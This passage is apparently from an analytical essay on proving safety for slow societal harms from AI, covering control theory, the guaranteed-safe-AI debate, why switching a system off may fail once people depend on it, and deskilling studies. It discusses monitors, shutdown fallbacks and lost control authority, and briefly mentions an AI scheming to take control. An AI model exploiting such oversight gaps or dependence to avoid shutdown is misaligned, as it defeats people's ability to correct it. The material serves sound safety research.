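Basir's test checks whether any sequence of events leads to failure. The council can change the rules to remove dangerous sequences of events that it controls. It doesn't control resignations, so a controlled invariant set is the better tool for them, because it shows whether the council can always respond in time. Suppose at most one reviewer resigns at a time, and the council can always fill the vacancy before the next one leaves. If the council issues two permits instead of three, cuts stop at a capacity of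 3, a resignation lowers it to 2, and hiring brings it back to 3.

### Whether a reachable failure must happen

Basir claims that if an unacceptable state is reachable, a system that keeps operating autonomously will eventually reach it. This is true if the monthly chance of reaching it never drops below some fixed level above zero. If that chance is at least 1% every month, regardless of what happened before, the probability of avoiding the state is at most 30% over ten years and about 0.2% over fifty.

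Eventual failure may not be certain if the chance of it shrinks over time. Suppose officials become more aware of the danger, so that their chance of issuing the fatal permit is 1 in 4 in the first month, 1 in 9 in the second, 1 in 16 in the third, and so on. The probability that they never issue it is then exactly one half, even over unlimited time. Failure would still be certain if the chances shrank more slowly, such as 1 in 2, 1 in 3, 1 in 4 and so on, because the sum of these chances is infinite, unlike the sum in the first example.

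Failure can also become impossible before it happens. If each month there is a 1% chance that officials issue the permit and a 1% chance that parliament permanently bans new permits, failure happens first in only about half of cases.

Basir's formal theorem makes a more cautious claim. If failure is reachable, neither a well-chosen objective nor oversight after the event can *guarantee* that it won't happen. A single path to failure, however unlikely, is enough to rule out a proof of safety. But the theorem doesn't show that every agency that uses a risk score will eventually lose its appeals office.

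### Whether a Petri net remembers more

A memoryless model, in which the next step depends only on the present state, can show how repeated correct actions add up to an unacceptable result if the state includes a running total, as in the pollutant example. Basir also argues that such models can't show this, but concedes later in the paper that memory can in principle be added to the state. Basir objects that the result is artificial, hard to audit and usually tied to rewards instead of firm limits. The objection about rewards applies only to some ways of using these models, since a safety filter on an augmented state imposes a firm limit without any rewards.

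A Petri net is memoryless too. The present marking alone determines which transitions can fire, so two histories that end in the same marking have the same possible futures. If a reviewer with twenty years' experience resigns and the council hires a trainee, capacity returns to its former value and the marking doesn't show the lost experience. To represent that loss, the modeller would have to add a place for experience, which is state augmentation.

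The net shows deferrals, cuts and permits as separate parts of a diagram, so an auditor can see which rule protects the reviewers and what would happen without it.

### How hard the check can be

Petri nets have a well-developed theory of reachability, as Basir says, but some of its main results are discouraging. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm can always determine whether a net can reach an exact marking. In 2021, Jérôme Leroux and, independently, Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski proved that the worst-case computation grows at least as fast as the Ackermann function, which outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials.

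Coverability, the question of whether a net can reach *at least* a given number of tokens in certain places, is easier to decide. Richard Lipton and Charles Rackoff showed in the 1970s that the memory required can still grow exponentially with the size of the net.

Which of the two questions applies depends on how the designer defines failure. Too much reliance is a coverability question, but too little review capacity isn't, because it means having too few tokens. If the council can never have more than five reviewers, the designer can add a place for vacancies, so that capacity and vacancies always add up to five. A capacity of one or below then means at least four vacancies, so the easier coverability method applies. If hiring has no upper limit, this conversion isn't available, and the problem is in general as hard as deciding whether an exact marking can be reached.

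Some safeguards can make it impossible to determine by algorithm whether a net can reach a forbidden marking. Basir's list of safeguards includes inhibitor arcs, which allow a transition to fire only when a place is empty. The council might use one to let the developer retrain the model only when no appeals are waiting. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two unlimited counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero, can imitate any computer program. A net with inhibitor arcs on two places of unlimited size can do the same, so no algorithm can determine this for every such net. Basir doesn't discuss this problem. The designer can avoid it by capping the number of waiting appeals, but then the net has to include what happens to a claimant who tries to appeal once the cap is reached.

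These are worst cases, and many practical nets are much easier. If each of the six places in Basir's net held at most 10 tokens, there would be at most 1.8 million markings, which a laptop can search. At 100 tokens each, there would be about a trillion. The permit example needs no search, because the designer only has to check that each transition leaves C − K unchanged. Not every safe net has such a simple proof, but a designer who is free to choose the rules can often make one possible.

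### What a token stands for

Basir's framework uses φ to connect the tokens in the calculation to what the council's residents care about, which is whether an appeal gets a fair hearing, but the paper doesn't explain how to construct φ. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which rates human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The paper acknowledges that this rating depends on the chosen assessment, involves value judgements, and leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

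A capacity of 2 could mean two experienced reviewers who overturn bad decisions, or two who have learned that their manager dislikes overturned decisions. The limit is just as uncertain, because two reviewers are enough for 200 appeals a month but not for the 500 that follow a faulty update. To withstand such a surge, the council needs all five reviewers and shouldn't issue any permits.

Kasirzadeh leaves the values of critical thresholds to other work, but suggests basing them on risk assessments, historical precedents and expert consensus, and updating them regularly. Experts may disagree about where erosion becomes failure, as residents did about the council meetings, and each update changes F. To the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to track, Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is a sensible reply for a regulator looking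 for warning signs, but a proof also requires someone to show that the model includes every route to failure. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build such models and validate them against historical data and controlled experiments.

Override rates are ambiguous evidence of erosion. Suppose officers override 12% of scores in the first year and 4% in the third. If the share of wrong scores also fell from 12% to 4%, there may have been no erosion. If it stayed at 12%, officers now miss at least two thirds of the errors.

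The council could distinguish these cases by planting errors. Each year, it could add 100 files with scores it knows are wrong to the officers' queue, then remove them before any claimant was affected. If officers caught 80 in the first year and 35 in the third, they would have become worse at reviewing, whatever the staffing figures showed. The council could also investigate a random sample of all claims. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, 200 such investigations in each would find about 10 frauds per neighbourhood, and the developer would see that the recorded difference came from the earlier investigations.

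A researcher could test the model as a whole if several councils introduced the score at different times. The researcher would fit the net to data from the early adopters, use it to predict where review would weaken among the later ones, and compare those predictions with the results of the planted-error tests. If they matched, that would support using the net in similar councils over similar periods, but it would provide little evidence about national governments over decades, where there are few comparable cases and no one can assign the technology at random.

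The permit rule makes the sharper prediction that the council never cuts review without using up a permit, which a single exception would disprove. If the finance department freezes hiring and two reviewers retire, capacity falls from 5 to 3 while all three permits remain. The permits would still allow the council three cuts, and the second would bring capacity down to 1.

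## What recursive feasibility would require

The council's permit rule protects reviewers only while someone counts them correctly and nobody cuts their posts some other way. Recursive feasibility needs similar conditions to hold at every step, because its proof continues the previous plan and adds one more safe action at the end. A robot's designers can test most of these conditions in a laboratory, but for a harm that develops over years in a town, the conditions depend on surveys, contracts, budgets and other people's decisions.

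### A state measured in time

The proof assumes that the controller knows the present state, but a council usually knows an old one. Suppose that an index of how much a town depends on its AI assistant must not exceed 100, and that it can rise by at most 2 points a month. A survey takes 6 months to produce a result, the council takes another 6 to decide what to do, and its decision needs 3 more to have any effect. The index can keep rising during all 15 months, so the council needs a margin of

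2 × (6 + 6 + 3) = 30 points

It therefore has to act on any survey that finds the index at 70 or above:

| Month | Event | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The survey finds the index at 70 | 70 |
| 6 | The council receives the result | 82 |
| 12 | The council decides | 94 |
| 15 | The decision takes effect | 100 |

The margin covers only how far the index could rise before the council reacts. If the council waited for a result of 80, the index could reach 110.

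The 30-point margin is a minimum because the calculation assumes continuous surveys. With one survey a year, the index could be just below the trigger at one survey and 24 points higher at the next, so the trigger has to be 46 instead of 70. If the survey can also underestimate the index by 3 points, the trigger has to be 43. If the council's measures only slow the rise and don't stop it, no margin is enough.

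A wide margin restricts the assistant long before most residents see anything wrong. Shortening the delays may be less restrictive. Agreeing the council's response in advance, so that a high result triggered it automatically, would save six months and 12 points. However, a response chosen years earlier may no longer suit the town.

### A model with bounded error

Suppose the index is at 60 and the council's measures should hold it there, but the model can be wrong by up to 2 points a month in either direction. A robust check has to allow for the worst case. After two months the predicted range is 56 to 64, and after 20 months it is 20 to 100, so any longer plan fails the check. Over the eight years that the newspaper takes to close, the range would extend 192 points in each direction. Errors that compound are even worse. A one-point error that grows by 5% a month exceeds 100 points in eight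 years.

The usual way to limit this growth is to plan on correcting deviations as they appear. Frauenknecht and colleagues predict a range of outcomes that widens at each step with the noise and the model's approximation errors, and they use this kind of feedback to keep the range narrow. The council's feedback arrives 15 months late. If it eventually cancels every deviation, only the last 15 months' deviations remain, and the range stops widening at 30 points in each direction, the margin calculated above. This works only if the council's measures can move the index by 2 points a month. If they can move it by only 1.5, half a point remains uncorrected each month in the worst case, and the range widens without limit.

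To keep a long plan manageable, a council might also plan month by month for the first year and year by year after that. *Model Predictive Control with Models of Different Granularity* (2021) points out that the standard proof doesn't apply to such plans. Once a month has passed, the old plan no longer lines up with the new one, since a budget fixed from January to December would now have to be fixed from February to January. The paper recovers the proof by assuming that a controlled invariant set for the short steps has a counterpart for the long ones.

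Some designs make sure that a learned model errs on the safe side. Derajić starts from a margin that the robot computes directly, such as the distance to an obstacle, and lets a neural network only subtract from it. The network can't make a collision with a known obstacle look safe, however wrong it is, but it can subtract too little and miss a collision that has become unavoidable. Most slow harms become unavoidable before they happen, so the design would protect a town much less than a robot. For example, it might not detect that an open newspaper is bound to close, though it would never classify a closed one as safe.

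### A behaviour bound that survives the system's influence

In a town, the largest errors are likely to concern people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a behaviour bound for each person in the model. It also gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles safely in tests. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the tests are no longer good evidence about the next million miles.

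A rule can sometimes provide a firmer bound than past behaviour. Suppose the newspaper has 8,000 subscribers and needs 4,000 to survive. If every subscription runs for a year and renewal dates are evenly spread, at most 667 can lapse in any month, whatever the assistant tells readers. The paper could lose half its subscribers in six months, which is too fast for a council that needs 15 months to respond. With 30-month subscriptions, at most 267 can lapse in a month, or 4,000 in 15 months, so the response would arrive just in time.

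This bound would hold even if the assistant became far more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. But it would fail if consumer law let readers leave early or a competitor paid off their contracts. It also works by taking away readers' freedom to cancel, and the proof doesn't include that loss.

Where no bound on the disturbances is credible, a controller can still be guaranteed to find a plan, but the plan may not be safe. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) allows disturbances of any size and constrains the predicted distribution of states instead of the worst case. Its proof starts each new plan from the distribution that the previous plan predicted, so a new plan exists even if something unforeseen has happened to the real system. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive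 Control* (2020) has the controller choose the action with the lowest probability of breaking the constraint. Such an action still exists when the range of disturbances changes, so the method is recursively feasible, but the lowest probability could be 90%.

### Limits that change

Suppose the index stands at 85, the council can hold it there, and parliament lowers the limit from 100 to 80 with immediate effect. The town is now in the failure set, and no plan can change that, although the controller has made no mistake. A town at 78 would also enter the failure set if pending effects were going to carry its index past 80.

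*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) avoids this problem by only letting constraints loosen, so that each later set of permitted states contains the earlier one. It also considers missions of fixed length, where the remaining plan gets shorter at every step and needs no extra action at the end. A town, however, has no final step, and a parliament that learns a harm is worse than it thought has good reason to tighten the limit.

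It can do so without breaking feasibility if it allows a transition period with its own guarantee. Suppose that the council can lower the index by 1 point a month, starting nine months from now, because it needs six months to decide and three for the decision to take effect. Parliament could then set the following limits:

| Month | Limit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 85 |
| 10 | 84 |
| 11 | 83 |
| 12 | 82 |
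| 13 | 81 |
| 14 onwards | 80 |

During the transition, the failure set contains all states above the current month's limit. Since parliament fixes the schedule in advance, the designer can add the month to the state, and the ordinary proof applies again. The safe plan is to hold the index at 85 until month 9 and then lower it at full speed. That plan leaves no margin for error, so a more careful parliament would lower the limit by half a point a month and reach 80 in month 19.

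The drawback is that the town spends more than a year above the level that parliament considers acceptable. If the harm is severe, it may be better to impose the new limit at once and admit that the guarantee has lapsed. The index falls at the same speed in either case, but nobody would then describe the town as safe while the index is still above the new limit.

### Control authority that lasts

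Every safe plan depends on someone still being able to carry out its actions when they are due. In the earlier reliance example, the assistant could lower the share of residents who rely on it alone for local news by 0.03 a month, while residents could raise it by 0.02. If the assistant's recommendations lose 2% of their effect each month because fewer residents remember what the newspaper was like, then after 21 months its full effort is weaker than the residents' push. No state is then safe for all time, even though a check in the first month would have shown ample control authority.

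An organisation can lose control authority while its formal rights stay the same. The council's contract may still entitle it to order changes to the assistant after the staff who knew how to specify them have left. If a change now takes nine months to take effect instead of three, the margin grows from 30 points to 42. A town at 65 was safe under the old delay but is now past the point at which the council should have acted.

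The council can detect this only by using its power from time to time. It could order a small change once a year, measure how long the change took and how far the index moved, and widen the margin if the response had slowed. This drill would reveal a loss of authority that the contract would not show, but it is weak evidence about a large change, and a supplier who expects it can prepare.

### A terminal set for a town

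In *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to approximate the set of states from which a robot arm can reach a standstill within a fixed number of steps. Their controller solves several planning problems at once, each of which requires the arm to be in that set at a different future moment. It then follows the plan in which the arm is in the set at the latest moment. In simulations with a three-joint arm, the controller completed up to 21% more tasks than the team's earlier method and failed in up to 6% fewer.

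A council could use the same flexibility to look for any date in the next five years when the town could be in a self-sustaining state, but such a state may not exist. A newspaper that loses 5% of its subscribers a year keeps losing them when everyone stops intervening. In the reliance example with a push of 0.02, the states up to 0.9 form a valid terminal set only because the assistant keeps recommending the paper indefinitely. Someone has to pay for this work, and all the other conditions have to hold for as long as it continues.

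An endowment would come closer to a standstill. A newspaper that costs £300,000 a year and has no other income could cover its costs from a £10 million endowment that earned 3% above inflation every year. Its survival would then depend on financial markets instead of readers, so the designer would have to bound investment losses, which is also hard but is a familiar problem.

The proof also requires a safe plan at the first step. A town that needs 15 months to respond has no such plan if its index is already at 95. Computing time hardly matters to a council that plans once a month, whereas Fontanari's robot arm has to compute a new plan every five milliseconds.

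### Small monthly risks over twenty years

When a designer can't rule out failure, the guarantee may limit its probability instead. Suppose that the chance of failure is 0.1% in each month, independently of other months. Over 20 years, or 240 months, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.21

A controller that always meets its monthly target therefore still has a 21% chance of failing within 20 years. Within 58 years, it is more likely than not to fail.

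Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic for errors in the model. If a policy is provably safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy is safe over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This assumes that ε bounds the chance of error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. A doubt that applies equally to every month doesn't accumulate, so a 5% chance that the model has been wrong from the beginning is still 5% after 240 months. The total probability of error grows because of new events, such as a change of owner or an unexpected update to the assistant.

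The total risk stays small only if the monthly risks add up to little. If the risk starts at 0.1% a month and the council halves it every year, the monthly risks add up to 2.4% over unlimited time, and the chance of ever failing can't exceed that, even if the months are not independent. But the monthly risk would have to fall to about one in a million by the eleventh year. Confirming that with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about three million comparable months without a failure.

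A more modest aim is to limit the risk over a fixed period. A monthly risk of about 0.004% would keep the total below 1% over 20 years. Alternatively, the system could move to a terminal set in which worst-case reasoning rules out any further risk. Dividing the period into shorter guarantees doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. A one-year guarantee at 0.1% a month carries a risk of about 1.2%, and renewing it 19 times brings the total back to 21%.

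### What four remedies leave unprotected

Designers can relax some of these conditions by updating the model, slowing the system down, limiting how long it may run, or promising less:

| Remedy | What it secures | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimation | A model and behaviour bound based on recent data | Plans that relied on an estimate that was too optimistic |
| Rate limits | More time to notice a change and respond | Slow growth that nobody stops |
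| Expiring permissions | A new check at fixed dates | Effects already under way when the permission ends |
| Constraints only on variables that the system controls | A guarantee that needs no behaviour bound | Harm that passes through people's choices |

*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) allows re-estimation and still guarantees that a plan will always exist, provided that one exists at the start and the set of possible parameter values never grows. Suppose the council first estimates the fastest rise in the index at 1 to 3 points a month, and data later narrow this to 1.5 to 2.5. The old plans could withstand 3 points, so they still pass. If a new version of the assistant then raises the true figure to 4, the council can keep its estimate and be wrong, or widen it and perhaps find that no plan passes. Frauenknecht and colleagues similarly assume that more data only improve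 their model and enlarge the region where they can trust it. That assumption is reasonable for a robot, whose physics stay the same, but less so for a town, which changes while the council studies it.

Rate limits reduce the margin needed. If the index can rise by only 1 point a month, 15 months of delay require 15 points instead of 30. But limiting how fast the system may change can also slow the response. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day needs 20 days to stop if its daily total may change by only 500 each day. In *Adaptive MPC for Constrained Trajectory Tracking of Uncertain LTI System* (2026), a rate limit makes the next permitted action depend on the last one. The set of available actions therefore changes at every step, and the proof has to show that the shifted plan still fits within it. For a social harm, it would be better to limit only increases and leave reductions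 unrestricted.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest expiring permissions as a way to make verification easier. A system runs for a fixed period, then stops or switches to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. This shortens each proof but not the delays in the town. With a rise of 1 point a month, a yearly permission and 15 months to respond, the index can rise 27 points after a review approves renewal, so the reviewer would have to refuse renewal above 73. Refusal must also be a realistic option once a town depends on the system, which the next section discusses.

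Constraints on the system's own actions are the easiest to prove. For example, an operator can guarantee that at least 30% of the assistant's answers about local news link to the newspaper. This guarantee holds however readers behave, even if none follow a link and the newspaper closes, so presenting it as protection for the newspaper would be misleading.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

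Researchers disagree about whether anyone can meet these conditions for AI systems in the wider world, a dispute that began with Dalrymple and colleagues. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative assurance built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. Their definition requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, which would include delayed effects and those that pass through other people.

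Their main argument is that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. Testers can miss serious failures, as when OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests are especially weak over long periods, because the situations a system encounters drift away from those in the test, and powerful AI will itself create new ones. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade as the theory of civil engineering improved.

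They respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They add that if an adequate model is impossible, then presumably no other method can ensure that a system meets the specification either.

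This last reply is right about guarantees, but people can reduce a harm without being able to model it. A council that cuts its decision time from six months to one is better protected against many harms that nobody has foreseen. Another of their replies is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true of an AI that schemes to take control, but it has little bearing on the newspaper, which closes without anyone planning it.

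Andrew Dickson wrote the most detailed criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For instance, the engineers of the Perseverance rover used formal verification to show that its landing software would run correctly. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proof didn't cover the rest. He expects that guarantees about AI will at best apply to rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

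One of Dickson's examples, misinformation, is a socially mediated harm. To prove that a chatbot's answer can't spread misinformation, a modeller would have to know what the recipient will do with the answer. The recipient might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds the model should include. True statements can also mislead people when taken out of context. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince others that the model matches the world.

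Defenders of the approach think its critics attack a stronger claim than its proponents make. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can involve probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann, a contributor to the original paper, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being precise. Dickson had argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would require a simulation of the whole human body. Ammann replies that to rule out infection, it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that kind of error is safe.

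The bound on lapsing subscriptions uses the same idea. It may greatly overstate how many readers leave, but it never understates the number while the contracts hold. Such bounds are hard to find for what people believe or want. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would construct one for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology.

Ammann also argues that guarantees over short periods can be enough. One suggested design is a safety filter that needs to look only two steps ahead. This is enough only because someone has already worked out which states the fallback policy can recover from. Doing this for a town requires knowing the delays, the behaviour bound and the terminal set.

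Ammann says the approach works best where the science is solid, as with electricity grids and supply chains, and concedes that it works less well where the outcome depends on individual people whose actions don't average out. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important.

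Differences between individual readers average out only to the extent that the readers are independent of one another. If each of 8,000 subscribers independently has a 1% chance of cancelling in a given month, the number of cancellations will almost always be between 53 and 107. If a popular new feature raises everyone's chance to 1.5% in some months, while in others it is 0.5%, the expected number is 120 or 40, and adding subscribers doesn't reduce this variation in the rate. An assistant that gives all its readers similar answers is a shared influence of this kind.

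The most prominent project has since moved away from its original plan. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI under David Dalrymple to develop the approach. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped looking for a team to develop the necessary machine-learning capabilities because Dalrymple now expected many of them to arrive soon without dedicated funding. In its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to modelling and verification tools. It also judged that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper workflow", in which such checks control what an AI may do, had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as its likely first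 applications.

These decisions make an early test on a social problem less likely. They responded to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so they don't show that world models can't support guarantees. Dalrymple has also become more pessimistic about timing. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported that he said the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best option was to control and mitigate the harm.

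*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it, so that a verifier can check their plans and detect when reality departs from the model. The paper describes a vision and cites early results for parts of it, such as measuring how much accuracy the simpler version loses. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or feedback, and can persist when the system updates its model. Even a small prediction error matters when a harm develops slowly. A model that overestimates monthly subscriber retention by one percentage point could predict a steady 8,000 subscribers for eight years while the real number fell to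 about 3,050.

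## Whether switching the system off is a safe fallback

A council that refuses to renew an assistant's permission may have to switch it off. Designers often rely on the off switch to work when everything else has failed, which amounts to using "off" as the terminal set. This is usually right for a robot arm. An arm at rest with its brakes on stays at rest, so the set is controlled invariant. A resting arm also seldom hurts anyone, so the set contains no failure states. Keeping the arm at rest requires no action from the controller, so it works even if the computer crashes.

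An aircraft cannot be safely switched off in flight. It can circle above an airport only until the fuel runs out, so the pilots must always keep enough to reach a runway. A service that people rely on every day may also be unsafe to switch off, unlike the robot arm.

### A theorem about stopping

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply the viability theory of the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin to AI agents that approve loans or transfer money. They are concerned that an agent can have permission for every single action and still become unsafe as its behaviour drifts. Their software tracks a state with seven entries:

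- the recent mix of transaction outcomes and the recent mix of tool calls
- how far each mix has drifted from a reference period
- a measure of bias between groups of customers
- a score for how unstable the monitoring itself has become
- the thresholds now in force

The acceptable region V contains the states in which drift, bias and instability are all below their thresholds. The controls are four of these thresholds, two for drift and one each for bias and instability. An automatic controller may leave each threshold alone or tighten it, but never loosen it, and it can always stop the agent. If u is the present list of thresholds, the permitted choices are

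R = { u′ : u′ ≤ u } ∪ { STOP }

where ≤ applies to each threshold separately. Let V† be the region V with all stopped states added. The theorem is that from every state in V†, the controller has a permitted way of staying in V† for ever. To prove it, Marín and Chaudhary let the controller leave the thresholds alone while the state is inside V, and choose STOP when the state reaches the edge.

They call the theorem "deliberately weak", and it is even weaker than this proof suggests, because a controller that stopped the agent at the first step would also satisfy it, without any monitoring or thresholds. The same construction works for any system. If the designer adds an action that leads to a new state, declares that state acceptable and lets the system remain there, every state belongs to the maximal safe set. In the pollutant example, a filter built this way could stop the system at a stock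 of 75 and count it as safe while the pending effects carried the stock past its limit.

The guarantee of safety therefore follows entirely from counting a stopped system as acceptable. The theorem shows that the controller never runs out of permitted actions, which is useful to a software engineer. It doesn't show that the last remaining action is a good one.

A stronger result would be that the agent can stay inside V without stopping. This requires the controller to tighten its thresholds fast enough to outweigh the fastest possible drift, which Marín and Chaudhary state as an operating assumption and leave to later work to test. Tightening works indirectly, since a lower threshold blocks more actions, which should push the agent's behaviour back towards the reference. At first, however, it reduces the drift margin, which the paper measures as a share of the threshold. With drift at 0.05,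 lowering the threshold from 0.085 to 0.06 cuts the margin from 41% to 17%. Each threshold also has a floor. If drift continues for years and nobody loosens the thresholds by hand, the controller may reach the floor and have to stop the agent.

In the paper's worked example, an agent screens 500 loan applications and blocks a growing share of those from a minority group. Without intervention, the gap between this group and everyone else would pass the limit of 0.25 at about application 481. At application 300, an index that averages all three constraints predicts failure after another 1,219 applications, although the bias constraint has only 181 left. Marín and Chaudhary describe this kind of estimate as conservative, but here it overstates the time left, which is dangerous. The controller intervenes at application 300 anyway, because the gap has crossed a separate target. All these figures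 come from equations with assumed inputs, and the paper reports no empirical tests.

The model ends at STOP, after which people take over. Marín and Chaudhary justify the rule against automatic loosening by arguing that too much restriction causes problems but can be reversed, whereas harm that has already happened cannot. This argument is convincing for a blocked bank transfer, which a clerk can approve the next morning, but less so for a service that people can no longer do without.

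### Why stopping can fail for slow harms

One reason switching the system off may not be a safe fallback is that it doesn't stop the effects the system has already set in motion. If readers have cancelled their subscriptions and the newspaper has given its reporters notice, switching off the assistant doesn't bring back the readers or the reporters.

Stopping the system can also do harm once people depend on it. Suppose the council switches off the assistant a year after the newspaper has closed. Residents then lose their only source of local news. If the failure set contains every state in which residents can't find out what the council is doing, the stopped state is in that set. Dependence served earlier as a measure of influence, but it matters here because residents have nowhere else to look, even if they have kept all their own opinions.

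The third difficulty is that people can become less able to stop a system in practice while keeping the formal right to do so. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated satisfactory use can make people's reliance on a system grow faster than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this is. If they are right, the official responsible will find it hardest to switch the system off after a long run of good results, because nobody will have prepared to work without it.

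### The last safe year to withdraw

Suppose the council lets an AI system decide housing benefit claims. It receives 100 claims a week, of which 40 are urgent because the claimant could lose their home. When the system arrives, the staff could still decide all 100 themselves. As experienced officers leave and the others get out of practice, this capacity falls by 5 claims a year:

C(t) = 100 − 5t

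The council can withdraw the system safely only if the staff can handle the urgent claims, so C must be at least 40 on the day of withdrawal. This means 5t ≤ 60, so the last safe withdrawal is in year 12. If the council needs two years to end the contract and move its records, and capacity keeps falling in the meantime, it has to decide by year 10.

| Year | Claims decided each week with the system | Claims the staff could decide without it | Position of the council |
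|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | Can stop at any time |
| 5 | 100 | 75 | Can stop at any time |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | Last chance to begin a two-year phase-out |
| 12 | 100 | 40 | Last safe withdrawal |
| 13 | 100 | 35 | Stopping leaves 5 urgent claims a week undecided |

Service quality never changes, so a monitor that measures only service quality gives no warning. Nothing visible changes in year 13, and claimants get their decisions as before, but from then on the town is safe only as long as the system keeps running. The supplier's bankruptcy, a cyberattack or a court order could stop it.

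The designer can repair the model by adding C to the state. A two-year phase-out is then safe to begin only while C is at least 50. Predicting how C will change is harder. If capacity fell by 5% a year instead of 5 points, it would be about 86 after three years instead of 85, a difference few councils could measure. Yet the last safe withdrawal would then come at almost year 18.

The requirement of 40 can also rise. If the system makes claiming so easy that the number of claims doubles, the council may have 80 urgent claims a week. Year 4 is then the last year in which the council can safely withdraw the system.

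### Evidence on lost skills

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

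With AI, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that used AI for every patient and recorded only its overall results would have seen about half the fall, and that smaller fall was not statistically significant. If the doctors really had lost skill, the rate with AI would have hidden much of the loss, as service quality does in the council's case.

It is uncertain whether the doctors lost skill. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who work faster may miss more, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing times important and expects some confounding to remain despite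 the statistical adjustments. The detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

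| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. This design suits the question better because it includes an actual withdrawal, but the result is inconclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

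Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of an effect, though on much simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then removed the assistant without warning. In the first experiment, the assisted group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74%. This gap probably overstates the effect, because weak participants could pass the entry requirement with the assistant's help. In a second experiment with an unassisted entry test, the figures were 71% and 77%. In a reading task, they were 76% and 89%.

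These sessions lasted about 15 minutes. They show that people who get help can do worse immediately afterwards, partly because they have practised less, but not whether the effect grows over years or how quickly it wears off. None of the studies gives an annual rate of loss, which the council would need to calculate its last safe year.

### The return of GPT-4o

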